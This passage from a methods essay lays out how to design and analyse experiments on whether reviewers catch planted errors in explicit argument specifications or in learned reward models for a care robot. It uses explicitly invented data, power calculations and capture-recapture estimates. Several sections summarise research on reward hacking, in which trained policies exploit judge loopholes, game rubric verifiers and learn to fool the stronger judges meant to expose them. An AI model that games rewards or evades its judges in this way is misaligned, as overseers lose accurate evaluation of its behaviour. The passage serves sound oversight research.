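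Reviewers can narrow the gap without training anything, by looking at what the untrained agent already tends to do. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies AI judges that wrongly accept some kinds of bad answer. It estimates how often each kind would earn a reward at the start of training:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat p$ is how often the starting policy gives that kind of answer, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a trick that fools the judge 80% of the time but appears in 1% of answers has an exposure of about 2. One that works only 10% of the time but appears in 20% of answers has an exposure of about 5, so the policy is likelier to learn it. In four test runs, predictions made before training correctly named the loophole that the policy would exploit in three.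 Predictions from the judge's error rate alone were wrong in all four.

Samples from the untrained agent would therefore also be useful to people reviewing the reward model. Readers of arguments should get them too, since seeing that a robot already tends to visit patients at night might prompt either group to ask what happens when it wakes them.

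## A worked study with sample sizes and estimates

This study and all its data are invented. A research team wants to know whether reviewers catch more planted errors in written arguments than in matched reward models. The team assigns each reviewer to one of four groups, which combine one of these two forms with one of two methods, inspection or watching a trained agent.

The team builds matched pairs for 20 unrelated tasks, including the care robot. Each task has a sound version and a version with one planted error, and each of the five kinds of error appears in four tasks. Every reviewer judges all 20 tasks but sees only one version of each, faulty for ten tasks and sound for the other ten. Which ten are faulty varies between reviewers.

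### Fixing the question in advance

Before recruiting anyone, the team writes down its main question: is the advantage of explicit arguments over learned reward models larger when reviewers inspect them than when reviewers watch agents? Four detection rates allow six pairwise comparisons, so a team that chose one after seeing the results could probably find one that supported the conclusion it wanted.

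The team also sets the smallest difference worth finding at 15 percentage points, say 60% against 45%, because it doubts that a smaller gain would justify the work of writing arguments. It uses its pilot only to check that reviewers understand the instructions, because the difference found in a small pilot is too imprecise to plan the study around. With 20 judgments per group, the margin of error would be about 31 points either way, so a true difference of 15 could easily show up as −10 or +40.

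### From 170 judgments to 33 reviewers

The simplest version of the study has only the two inspection groups. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the detection rates, the number of independent judgments of faulty specifications that each group needs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84\times(0.24+0.2475)}{0.0225} \approx 170.$$

An estimated difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would fall below that threshold by chance half the time. If the true difference were 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total, the study would have 80% *power*, meaning that it would detect the difference four times out of five.

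Ten judgments by one reviewer are not independent, because some people are better at this than others. If the correlation between judgments by the same reviewer is $\rho = 0.1$, the required number grows by the factor

$$1+(10-1)\times 0.1 = 1.9,$$

which gives 170 × 1.9 = 323 judgments, or 33 reviewers per group. The correlation is a guess, and it matters. At 0.05 the study would need 25 reviewers per group, and at 0.3 it would need 63.

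Giving each reviewer more work has diminishing returns. If the correlation between judgments by the same reviewer is 0.1, ten judgments carry as much information as 5.3 independent ones, 20 carry as much as 6.9, and no number of them can carry more than ten independent ones would. Doubling the workload from ten judgments to 20 would reduce the group only from 33 reviewers to 25, and tired reviewers might do worse.

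### Why the interaction needs four times as many

The team's main question is about an *interaction*, a difference between two differences. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why interactions need large samples. Suppose there are $N$ independent judgments, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. Comparing one half with the other gives a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. An interaction compares four quarters, and the variances of all four means add up, so its standard error is $4\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. Halving a standard error takes four times the sample. Detecting an interaction of 15 points therefore takes 264 reviewers, 66 in each of four groups, compared with 66 in total for the simple comparison.

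An interaction of 15 points is a reasonable size to plan for. If the matched pairs are good, form should make no difference to reviewers who watch agents, so the interaction should be about as large as the effect of form under inspection. If arguments also helped these reviewers by 7.5 points, the interaction would be only 7.5 points and the study would need 1,056 reviewers.

Adding the two watching groups while keeping 33 reviewers per group would reduce power from 80% to 51%, according to a calculation for this situation by Data Colada, a blog about research methods. At 51% power, significant results would overstate the interaction by about 40% on average, because only overestimates tend to reach significance.

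### Four results and what they answer

The team recruits all 264 reviewers. Each group makes 660 judgments of faulty specifications and 660 of sound ones. The false-alarm rate happens to be 20% in every group, so the team can compare detection rates without converting them to $d'$.

| Errors caught (invented data) | Inspection | Watching an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Arguments** | 396 of 660 (60%) | 330 of 660 (50%) |
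| **Reward model** | 231 of 660 (35%) | 363 of 660 (55%) |

These rates give four differences of interest. The intervals allow for the correlation between one reviewer's judgments.

| Comparison | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments inspected, minus reward model watched | +5 | −2 to 12 |
| Arguments minus reward model, both inspected | +25 | 18 to 32 |
| Arguments minus reward model, both watched | −5 | −12 to 2 |
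| Interaction: 25 − (−5) | +30 | 20 to 40 |

The +5 comes from the naive comparison between reading arguments and the usual practice of watching an agent that learned from a reward model. It estimates how much a developer would gain in practice by changing both form and method at once, and that gain is small and may be zero.

These data support the advocates' claim, which concerns the +25: when people examine the specification itself, they catch 25 points more errors in arguments than in reward models. The naive comparison shows a difference of only 5 points because it compares inspecting arguments with watching reward models, and for reward models, inspection catches 20 points fewer errors than watching (25 − 20 = 5). For a developer who intends to keep using reward models, that 20-point difference matters more than any of the results about arguments.

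The −5 is mainly a check on the matching. Its interval includes zero, so there is no clear sign that the two forms produced different agents, though a difference of several points is still possible. The +30 is the estimate for the main question. Averaging the effect of form over both methods would give +10, which is not the effect under either inspection or watching.

Results for each kind of error are much less precise. Each group made only 132 judgments per kind, so the comparison under inspection has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The true uncertainty is larger, because that margin doesn't account for having only four errors of each kind.

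### A model with reviewers and specifications

The intervals above treat the 20 planted errors as if they were the only errors anyone cared about. A mixed-effects logistic model can allow for differences between errors as well as between reviewers. If $p_{rs}$ is the probability that reviewer $r$ catches the error in specification $s$, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p_{rs}}{1-p_{rs}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 I + \beta_3 A I + u_r + v_s.$$

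$A$ is 1 for arguments and 0 for a reward model, and $I$ is 1 for inspection and 0 for watching. The term $u_r$ is higher for reviewers who catch more errors than average, and $v_s$ is higher for errors that are easier to catch. The model assumes both are normally distributed around zero. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1.

If we ignore $u_r$ and $v_s$, the four detection rates give $\beta_0 = 0.20$, $\beta_1 = -0.20$, $\beta_2 = -0.82$ and $\beta_3 = 1.23$. Fitting the model with both terms would give coefficients somewhat larger in magnitude, because they would describe a typical reviewer and a typical error instead of the average over all reviewers and errors.

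In this coding, $\beta_1$ is the effect of arguments when $I$ is 0, that is, when reviewers watch agents, not their overall effect. Their effect under inspection is $\beta_1+\beta_3 = 1.02$, which multiplies the odds of a catch by about 2.8. Gelman recommends coding each variable as −0.5 and 0.5 to make the coefficient an average effect.

*Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* points out that an interaction can appear on one scale and not on another. Suppose arguments raised detection from 50% to 60% under one method and from 80% to 90% under the other. Both increases are 10 percentage points, so the interaction is zero on that scale, but in log-odds the second increase is twice the first. The team defined its smallest worthwhile difference in percentage points, so it should convert the model's predictions back to that scale before answering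 its main question.

The model can also let the advantage of arguments vary from error to error. If that advantage had a standard deviation of 20 points, a sample of 20 errors would add a standard error of $20/\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ points, and the interval around +25 would widen from 18–32 to about 14–36. Reducing this added uncertainty would require planting more errors, not recruiting more reviewers. The watching groups have a similar problem, since all 33 reviewers who watch the same agent see the result of a single training run. Distinguishing an error that is hard to catch from an unlucky run requires training several agents on the same specification.

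### Estimating the errors nobody found

Natural errors have no answer key, so nobody knows what share the reviewers caught. *Capture–recapture* estimates the total number of errors from the overlap between two searches. Biologists use it to count animals by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many animals in the next catch are marked.

Suppose that inspection of a specification finds 12 natural errors, watching an agent trained on it finds 10, and 4 of these are the same. Inspection caught 4 of the 10 errors that watching found, or 40%. If it also caught 40% of all the errors, its 12 finds imply a total of

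$$\hat N = \frac{12 \times 10}{4} = 30.$$

The two methods together found 18 different errors, so about 12 of the estimated 30 remain undetected. The estimated total depends heavily on the overlap between the methods. It would be 40 with an overlap of 3 and 24 with an overlap of 5. Chapman's common correction for small samples gives $\frac{13\times 11}{5}-1 = 27.6$, with a standard error of nearly 7.

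Software engineers have used the idea for decades. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces it to Mills, who planted artificial defects in programs before testing. In the care-robot setting, if reviewers caught 60% of planted errors and nine natural ones, his method would estimate 15 natural errors in total. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the natural ones. Eick and colleagues later treated each inspector's list of real defects as a separate capture.

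Briand and colleagues tested such estimates on requirements documents that professionals at NASA had inspected and whose defects were already known. The estimates tended to be too low, and no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Low estimates are expected when some defects are easy for everyone to find, because the inspectors' lists then overlap more than they would if the searches were independent.

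Inspection and watching may well err in the opposite direction. Runeson, Andersson and colleagues (2006), in *What do we know about Defect Detection Methods?*, compared 12 studies and concluded that different methods find different types of defect, and in AuxSpec reading and proof attempts had only three errors in common. Suppose the 18 errors in the example consist of ten wrong labels and eight loopholes that agents exploit:

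| | Found by inspection | Found by watching | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Loopholes | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| All errors together | 12 | 10 | 4 | 30 |

Estimating the two kinds of error separately gives a total of 18, so there may be none left to find. The pooled estimate of 30 is too high because each method mostly misses the errors the other catches. Separate estimates are better in principle, but an overlap of two errors is too small to rely on. A third search, perhaps by an AI reviewer, would help more, because we can't tell from two lists alone whether the searches are independent.

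False alarms also inflate the estimate, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. If two of the 12 errors from inspection were false, the estimate should have been 25. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis*, measured this effect in a very large computer-checked proof, where they had a complete record of which parts used which. When they combined that record with a text search whose matches were 82% correct, the estimated number of uses across files was 22% too high. The 95% interval ran from 90,654 to 91,930, but the true number was 74,660, so a narrow interval is no evidence that the method's assumptions hold.

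Judges must also recognise when two reports describe the same error. An inspector might write that A3 has the wrong label, while a watcher writes that the robot ignored a confused patient. If the judges miss one match, the overlap falls from 4 to 3 and the estimate rises from 30 to 40. Capture–recapture also cannot count errors that neither method could ever catch, such as a latent one that no reader would think of.

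### Catches per hour and per dollar

A method can find more errors simply because people spend longer on it. Runeson, Stefik and Andrews (2014), in *Variation Factors in the Design and Analysis of Replicated Controlled Experiments*, report three experiments in which students looked for nine faults in short programs. In the first, testers detected an average of 3.27 faults and inspectors 2.43. In the second, which used the same design and programs, the averages were almost equal, at 3.00 and 2.93. But the testers took 152 minutes and the inspectors 93, so inspectors found 1.94 faults an hour and testers 1.20. In the third, which used different programs and an enforced time limit, inspectors found three times as many faults as testers. Participants also reported about as many false faults as real ones, and the time spent dismissing false reports should count as part of the time a method takes.

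Pooled results do not settle whether inspection or testing finds defects faster. *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) reports a mean of 1.87 defects per hour for inspection and 1.26 for testing, but a median of 1.18 for inspection and 1.5 for testing.

In the invented study, a developer has 200 specifications to check, half of them faulty. Reviewers take 12 minutes to inspect a set of arguments, 15 to query a reward model and 18 to watch an agent. Their time costs $50 an hour, and training an agent costs $20.

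| Invented data | Caught | Hours | Caught per hour | Caught per $1,000, with training | Caught per $1,000, without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments, inspected | 60 | 40 | 1.50 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Reward model, inspected | 35 | 50 | 0.70 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Arguments, agent watched | 50 | 60 | 0.83 | 7.1 | 16.7 |
| Reward model, agent watched | 55 | 60 | 0.92 | 7.9 | 18.3 |

Inspecting arguments is cheapest whether or not the cost of training agents is counted. For reward models, the cheaper method depends on why the agents were trained. If developers train agents only to look for errors, inspecting the reward model catches almost twice as many errors per dollar as watching the agents. If they would have trained the agents anyway, watching catches more per dollar. The real cost of watching is probably in between, because an agent that learned from a faulty specification has to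 be trained again. With the cost of 55 repeated runs included, watching catches 13.4 errors per $1,000, almost the same rate as inspection.

These figures exclude the effort of creating the specifications, which may differ a great deal between writing arguments and collecting human choices. They also exclude repairs. Wagner gives an average repair time of 2.71 hours for a defect found by inspecting code and 3.46 hours for one found by testing small parts of a program. Repair takes longer after testing because the tester sees a failure and still has to find its cause. At these rates, fixing an error would take longer than finding it.

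Missed errors also cost money, so the method with the most catches per dollar is not always the best choice. With training included, watching agents costs $4,500 more than inspecting the reward models and catches 20 more errors. The extra cost is justified if a missed error does more than $225 of damage, which is a small amount for a robot that handles medicine.

Training length also affects the study's cost. In the CHERRL experiments by Wang and colleagues, training for 500 steps instead of 120 exposed twice as many of the planted biases. AI observers added little to the cost, at $0.003 to $1.56 per run, and the one that most accurately identified when exploitation began cost about $0.05. An experimenter could save checkpoints during training and report the detection rate at several of them to show developers what a shorter run would have missed.

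## Confounds and how to control them

Crossing form with method separates the two main influences on detection. But something other than readability could still explain a lead like the arguments' 25 points over reward models in the worked study. For example, the arguments might be unusually short, or the reviewers might be better at reading than at testing.

### Errors in grounding

A set of arguments can be sound even when the component that applies it makes mistakes. If the care robot fails to recognise that a patient is confused, it won't apply A3 or call anyone, although a reader would find nothing wrong with the arguments. A reward model that works directly from the robot's observations has to both recognise the situation and evaluate it, so the same failure counts as an error in the reward model. Leaving these grounding errors out of the score therefore favours arguments.

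Suppose that the arguments contain ten errors and their grounding component another ten, while the reward model contains 20. Reviewers catch six errors in the arguments, none in the grounding component and seven in the reward model. If only errors in the specification count, the catch rate is 60% for arguments and 35% for the reward model. If errors in the grounding component also count, the rate for arguments falls to 30%, below that of the reward model, because half of the errors are in a component that reviewers don't inspect.

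*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) shows how to score the two kinds of error separately. The researchers trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions, with rewards based on written rubrics. Another model, the verifier, decided which criteria each answer met. To find grounding errors, the researchers gave the same answers and rubrics to three stronger models and looked for criteria that the verifier had credited but all three rejected. To find faults in the rubrics, they compared the verdicts of strong judges that used the rubric with those of strong judges that did not.

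During training with a weak verifier, the three models rejected a growing share of the newly credited criteria, rising from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. But according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The rubrics mostly rewarded completeness, and the trained model's answers had become less accurate and less concise. Better grounding could not correct for what the rubrics left out. CHERRL showed the opposite problem, with biased judges applying sound rubrics.

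In the care-robot study, the explicit arguments and the reward model can start from the same list of facts, such as whether the patient is confused. In the main comparison, the experimenter should give both systems the correct facts, so that only the specifications are tested. In a second comparison, both systems should work from raw observations, and the experimenter should count every wrong decision. When the arguments lead to a wrong decision, the experimenter can replace the facts the robot recognised with the true ones and rerun the case. If the decision is now right, the error was in grounding. A reward model trained on raw observations has no separate facts to replace, so the two systems can be compared only on their total number of wrong decisions.

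The boundary between the two kinds of error will sometimes be disputable. In 36% of the wrong credits that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, the criterion had several parts and the verifier gave credit when only some of them were met. If A3 applied only to patients who are "confused and not merely tired", a component that checked only for confusion would make the same mistake. One could blame the component, or whoever wrote a condition so easy to misapply.

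### Seeing a formula and missing its mistakes

Readable specifications might also distract people from errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran four pre-registered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Some participants saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features of the apartment or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed.

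To test whether people notice large mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it overpriced the apartment.

| Experiment | People | Main change | Correction of the mistake by people who saw the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Smaller (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Smaller (p < 0.001) |
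| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning that the apartment was unusual | Smaller without the warning (p < 0.001), no significant difference with it (p = 0.996) |

People who saw the two-feature formula predicted its output better than the other participants, so they understood it, but they still didn't correct enough for its mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra figures drew attention away from the unusual apartment. In the first two experiments, participants had also just guessed what the model would predict, and an accurate guess may have anchored them to the model's price, which was too high.

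These participants were pricing apartments, not reviewing the formula for faults. The researchers were looking for faults, and by reading the formula they saw that it put too much value on extra bathrooms. They designed the unusual apartments to exploit that. Reviewers of the care robot will have instructions to find errors, which makes them more like the researchers, while a nurse who glances at the arguments during a shift is more like the participants.

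Nobody seems to have repeated the test of large mistakes exactly. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested how far the findings generalise. Its 796 participants had to choose the more accurate of two models of Airbnb prices, using charts of the features that mattered most to each. The group that saw random charts as a placebo chose correctly 54.8% of the time. Groups with charts of two simple kinds of model scored 50.9% and 54.2%, and a group with charts from SHAP, a method for explaining complex models, scored 61.6%. The number of features in the chart made no detectable difference.

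The placebo group did even better on one version of the data, at 60.2%, perhaps because people chose the model with the smaller displayed error. Reviewers of the care robot could also beat chance without using what they read. One way to measure this is to give some reviewers of reward models a plausible rubric unrelated to the model.

Findings from other studies differ on whether explanations help. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people used a model to help them predict bicycle rentals. Seeing charts of how the model worked had no significant effect on their willingness to use it or on their accuracy. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) tested people on an AI system that turns questions into database queries. Those who saw the most detailed explanations were the most inclined to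 accept its output, and those who saw only its confidence were better at spotting wrong answers. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports an exploratory experiment in which people relied less on a wrong AI system when its explanation was more salient.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports different results for two groups of experts who checked an AI system's predictions. Factory workers inspecting electronic products overruled 96.9% of the wrong predictions when a heatmap showed where the system had found a possible defect, and 86.4% without one. Radiologists overruled 50.8% with heatmaps and 57.7% without, although heatmaps improved their overall accuracy.

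Explanations may help most when they direct attention to the mistake and do harm when they distract from it, though this doesn't obviously explain the radiologists' results. The third and fourth apartment experiments removed the harm with simple changes, so the care-robot study should test a similar change. Before seeing the specification, some reviewers of each form could write down what the robot should do for several kinds of patient.

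### Small tasks and easy errors

Researchers have mostly tried explicit specifications on small tasks, which favours arguments over reward models in the comparison. The care robot has three arguments and therefore six possible attacks, counting each direction separately. ORLA's football players had 39 arguments and 1,482 possible attacks, too many for anyone to check as carefully. A reward model also gets harder to test as its task grows, but the work depends on how many situations are worth trying, not directly on the number of arguments.

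If explicit arguments have a lead because their specifications are small, the lead should shrink as the specifications grow. To test this, an experimenter can build each task in several sizes, with perhaps 5, 20 and 80 arguments, and plant the same error in each. The apartment experiments give some reason to expect an effect. Of the four ways of presenting the model, showing all eight features of the formula led to the least accurate price estimates, although the number of features had no strong effect on how well people corrected the large mistake. Even 80 arguments may be too few to represent a specification for a general-purpose assistant, and developers may not write arguments at all for the tasks where the arguments would be hardest to read.

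The planted errors may also be too obvious. Real judges have many subtle biases at once that are hard to tell apart, so Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, in which the planted bias is isolated and known. In the first two apartment experiments, seeing the formula made people accept more of its mistake about the invented apartment with three bathrooms. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people were from the model's price. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* gave physicians deliberately extreme unsafe advice from an AI system and warns that borderline advice might produce different results.

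Obvious planted errors probably favour arguments, because any reader will notice a strange sentence, but a tester sees an absurd score only by asking for it. To make the planted errors more realistic, the experimenter can copy natural errors from two teams working from the same description, one writing arguments and the other training a reward model. The experimenter takes half the errors from each team and plants all of them in both forms. This leaves out natural errors that have no counterpart in the other form.

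The mix of errors also matters. *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) describes a method for checking written requirements against existing software, and compares its results with an audit by professional analysts of 396 requirements for a business system. The analysts judged 20 requirements wrong and 52 incomplete, so 72% of the defects were a kind of omission. In the worked study, only one planted error in five was an omission.

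Suppose that readers of arguments catch 30% of omissions and 67.5% of other errors. They would then catch 60% of all errors if omissions made up 20% of them, but only 40.5% if omissions made up 72%. An experimenter can correct for this by reweighting the results for each kind of error, given a reasonable estimate of how common each kind is. That estimate is the least reliable part of the correction, because an audit can only count the defects that the auditors noticed.

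Half of the specifications in the worked study were faulty, which is also unrealistic. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that people miss a high proportion of targets that appear only rarely. If one specification in twenty were faulty, a reviewer would have to judge 200 to see ten faulty ones, which would take 40 hours at 12 minutes each. A smaller group of reviewers could work at the realistic fault rate to show roughly how much detection falls and whether it falls equally for both forms.

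### Reviewers, assistants and time

The choice of reviewers can favour either explicit arguments or learned reward models. Nurses can read arguments without training but may never have tested a model, while machine-learning engineers may find testing a model easier than judging what counts as respect for a patient. The study should recruit both groups and report their results separately, because if arguments help nurses but not engineers, an average over both groups won't accurately describe either one.

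Practice can reduce the difference. In Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, people without medical training looked for cancers in mammograms, but only after scoring above 70% in a training session. An experimenter could similarly require reviewers of the care robot to reach a set score on practice specifications first. But the same score may be easier to reach in one form than in the other, and trained reviewers no longer resemble the ordinary users Chaput hopes to involve.

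AI assistance could also help people find errors in either arguments or reward models. A language model can read a long list of arguments in seconds, and it can just as easily write thousands of test cases for a reward model. The experimenter should therefore offer the same assistant to both groups and measure how often each group catches errors with and without it.

The timing and description of the assistance matter too. In Kunar's earlier study, people missed fewer cancers, with no increase in false alarms, if they searched each image themselves before seeing the AI system's marks. In the later study, telling people the marks' accuracy increased their false alarms and lowered their sensitivity $d'$. It did not change how many cancers they missed, so an experimenter who counted only misses would have found no harm.

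Reviewers should therefore record one verdict before they see the assistant's report and another afterwards, to show what the assistant contributed. Repairs need a separate check. In the software study by Erata and colleagues, an expert examined 30 edits a language model had made to written requirements and found that five introduced incorrect claims. A test in which reviewers always give their own verdict first may still underestimate how much people rely on an assistant in ordinary work, where many would read its report first.

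Unequal time is easier to control. Senoner and colleagues gave both groups of factory workers 35 minutes for 200 images, and both took about five seconds per image, with or without heatmaps. In the study of physicians, some explanations were charts and others were long passages of text, so the researchers could not tell whether people looked longer at some explanations because they were interested or because there was more to read.

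A single time limit can favour the form that is quicker to review. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of errors in arguments after 10 minutes and 55% after 30, while for reward models they catch 25% and then 60%. The detection rate would be higher for arguments if the session ended at 10 minutes, but higher for reward models if it ended at 30. The experimenter should record the time of each report and show the detection rate at several times. Even with equal time and comparable tools, one group may put in more effort, and a tool refined for years will outperform one the experimenter wrote for the study.

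### Strength of training

In CHERRL, longer training exposed more of the planted biases, so a study that trains its agents only briefly will understate how well watching them works compared with inspection. Training can also create a false difference between explicit arguments and learned reward models when their rewards differ in scale. The simplest reward computed from arguments is 1 for the supported action and 0 for the other, a gap of 1, while the matched reward model separates the two actions by about 2.94.

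Suppose that the robot starts out equally likely to call or not, and that training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, with strength $\beta = 1$. The probability that the trained robot takes the action with the higher reward is then

$$\sigma(1) \approx 0.73 \quad\text{with the arguments}, \qquad \sigma(2.94) \approx 0.95 \quad\text{with the reward model}.$$

If both specifications contain the same error, the robot using the argument-based reward makes the resulting mistake in 73% of the affected cases, and the robot using the learned reward model makes it in 95%. Watchers would therefore find the error more easily in the reward model, even though both specifications rank the same option highest in every decision. In the four-group design, this would make arguments look worse among watchers and so inflate the interaction. Multiplying the argument-based reward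 by 2.94 removes the difference.

Both agents should also start from the same policy, because an agent's abilities affect how visible an error becomes. Once a policy in CHERRL began to exploit a bias, the rewarded feature usually spread by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the bias towards a particular format, which the untrained model produced only 66% of the time when asked, compared with 95% or more for the other three features.

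More training doesn't always make errors easier to notice. *Checking the Checkers* describes policies trained with judges that reason before giving a score. These policies learned to produce answers that also fooled the stronger judge meant to reveal the problem. An experimenter who reports results from several points in training should therefore separate how many errors the agent exploits from how many of those the watchers flag. No amount of training is neutral, but a developer can look up the result closest to the amount they plan to use.

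### Catches before and after release

An error caught before training can be fixed with an edit, but one caught after release may be caught too late for some patients. Counting both equally favours finding errors by watching the system's behaviour. Wang and colleagues point out that reward hacking is often visible only after training has gone wrong.

Two methods can have equal detection rates even if one catches errors later, after more patients have been harmed. Suppose inspection and watching each catch 60 of 100 errors. Inspection catches all 60 before training, while watching catches 20 during training and 40 after release, when each of those 40 has already harmed five patients, or 200 in total. The experimenter can record whether each catch came before training, during training, in final tests or after a mock release, in which the agent faces new simulated patients and reviewers receive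 reports of what it did.

Better monitoring can catch some errors earlier. With the weak verifier, the medical model of Mahmoud and colleagues scored highest on an independent health test at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the verifier's score kept rising. The researchers found a warning sign that needs no outside judge, a measure that compares the probability the model assigns to its own answers with and without the rubric. In all four main training runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the point where the panel of stronger models rated the answers highest. People monitoring training could use it to decide when to look for an error, but not to identify the error.

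Tests before release can miss an error if they rely on the faulty specification. Erata and colleagues warn that a mistake in written requirements may pass into both the new software and its tests. Likewise, a tester who decided what the care robot should do using arguments without A3 would approve a robot that ignores confusion. Testers should therefore judge behaviour against the recorded intention.

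Any weighting by stage depends on assumptions about harm after release, which a simulation can't settle. Late catches also deserve some credit, because some concern errors that nobody would have thought to look for earlier, as with OpenAI's goblins. Reporting the number of catches at each stage is better than combining them into one score.

### Errors and disputes about values

When people can read the values in a specification, some may object only because they would have ranked those values differently. Counting these objections as false alarms makes error detection in arguments look worse than it should. But if the experimenter counts any flag on a faulty specification as a catch, the same objections inflate the detection rate for arguments, even when nobody found the actual error.

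Experts can disagree in this way even about software. Erata and colleagues check a program's written requirements by asking questions about the program and comparing the answers from its code with those from the requirements. A mismatch suggests that the requirements are wrong or incomplete. Five specialists reviewed 24 such findings for a credit-card application. A majority confirmed 15 findings and rejected seven, and two ended in ties. Agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13 on the 18 findings for which all five reviewers gave a verdict.

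The specialists disagreed mainly about screens and navigation. On the ten findings in that area, they split 24 to 24, with two abstentions, over whether the defect was genuine. On the seven findings about data and rules, 34 of 35 votes were for a genuine defect. The specialists disagreed about which parts of the old interface a new system should keep, and more careful reading could not have settled this because the intended scope was unclear.

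The care-robot study needs separate categories for three kinds of report. If a reader notices that A3 is missing, they have found an error. If they say that safety should come first, they have raised a dispute, because the home has decided otherwise. If they ask what the robot should do for a patient who is confused only at night, and the recorded intention doesn't cover such patients, they have found a gap in the intention. Reviewers should say whether the specification departs from what the home says it wants and, separately, whether they disagree with what the home wants. The judges who score the reports then classify each one against the recorded intention.

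The classification can change the result considerably. Suppose readers judge 40 faulty and 40 sound sets of arguments. They flag 24 of the faulty sets and 12 of the sound ones, but six of the flags on faulty sets and eight of those on sound sets contain only a dispute.

| Treatment of disputes | Faulty sets flagged | Sound sets flagged | Sensitivity $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted like any other flag | 24 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 0.78 |
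| Removed from sound sets only | 24 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 1.53 |
| Removed from both | 18 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 1.16 |

Only the last row measures how well readers detect errors. Removing disputes only from the false alarms would make readers look much better at this than they are.

Advocates of explicit arguments can reply that exposing disputes is itself a benefit. People affected by a robot have an interest in its values, whether or not those values match the developers' intentions. When the daughter in the earlier example objects to ranking autonomy first, the home may have to defend a decision it had barely considered. Leofante and colleagues want AI systems to allow this kind of challenge. A reward model's weights may contain the same priority for autonomy without anyone noticing.

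This is a good reason to measure disputes, but they need a separate score. The experimenter can count the distinct disputes that reviewers raise in each form, then show them to the people responsible for the robot without saying which form prompted them. The useful results are how many disputes these people had not already considered and how many lead them to change their intention or record a reason for keeping it. Reviewers of reward models should also be able to raise disputes, since a tester who sees that the robot never calls for lucid patients can object to that.

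A raw count of disputes would favor explicit arguments just because they state controversial principles. Almost any ranking of autonomy and safety will upset somebody. Even the better measures depend on whom the home chooses to listen to. If a dispute leads the home to change its intention, a specification that was correct when the reviewers read it becomes an error under the new intention. The experimenter should therefore keep scoring detection against the intention recorded at the start, and count the change as a result of the dispute.
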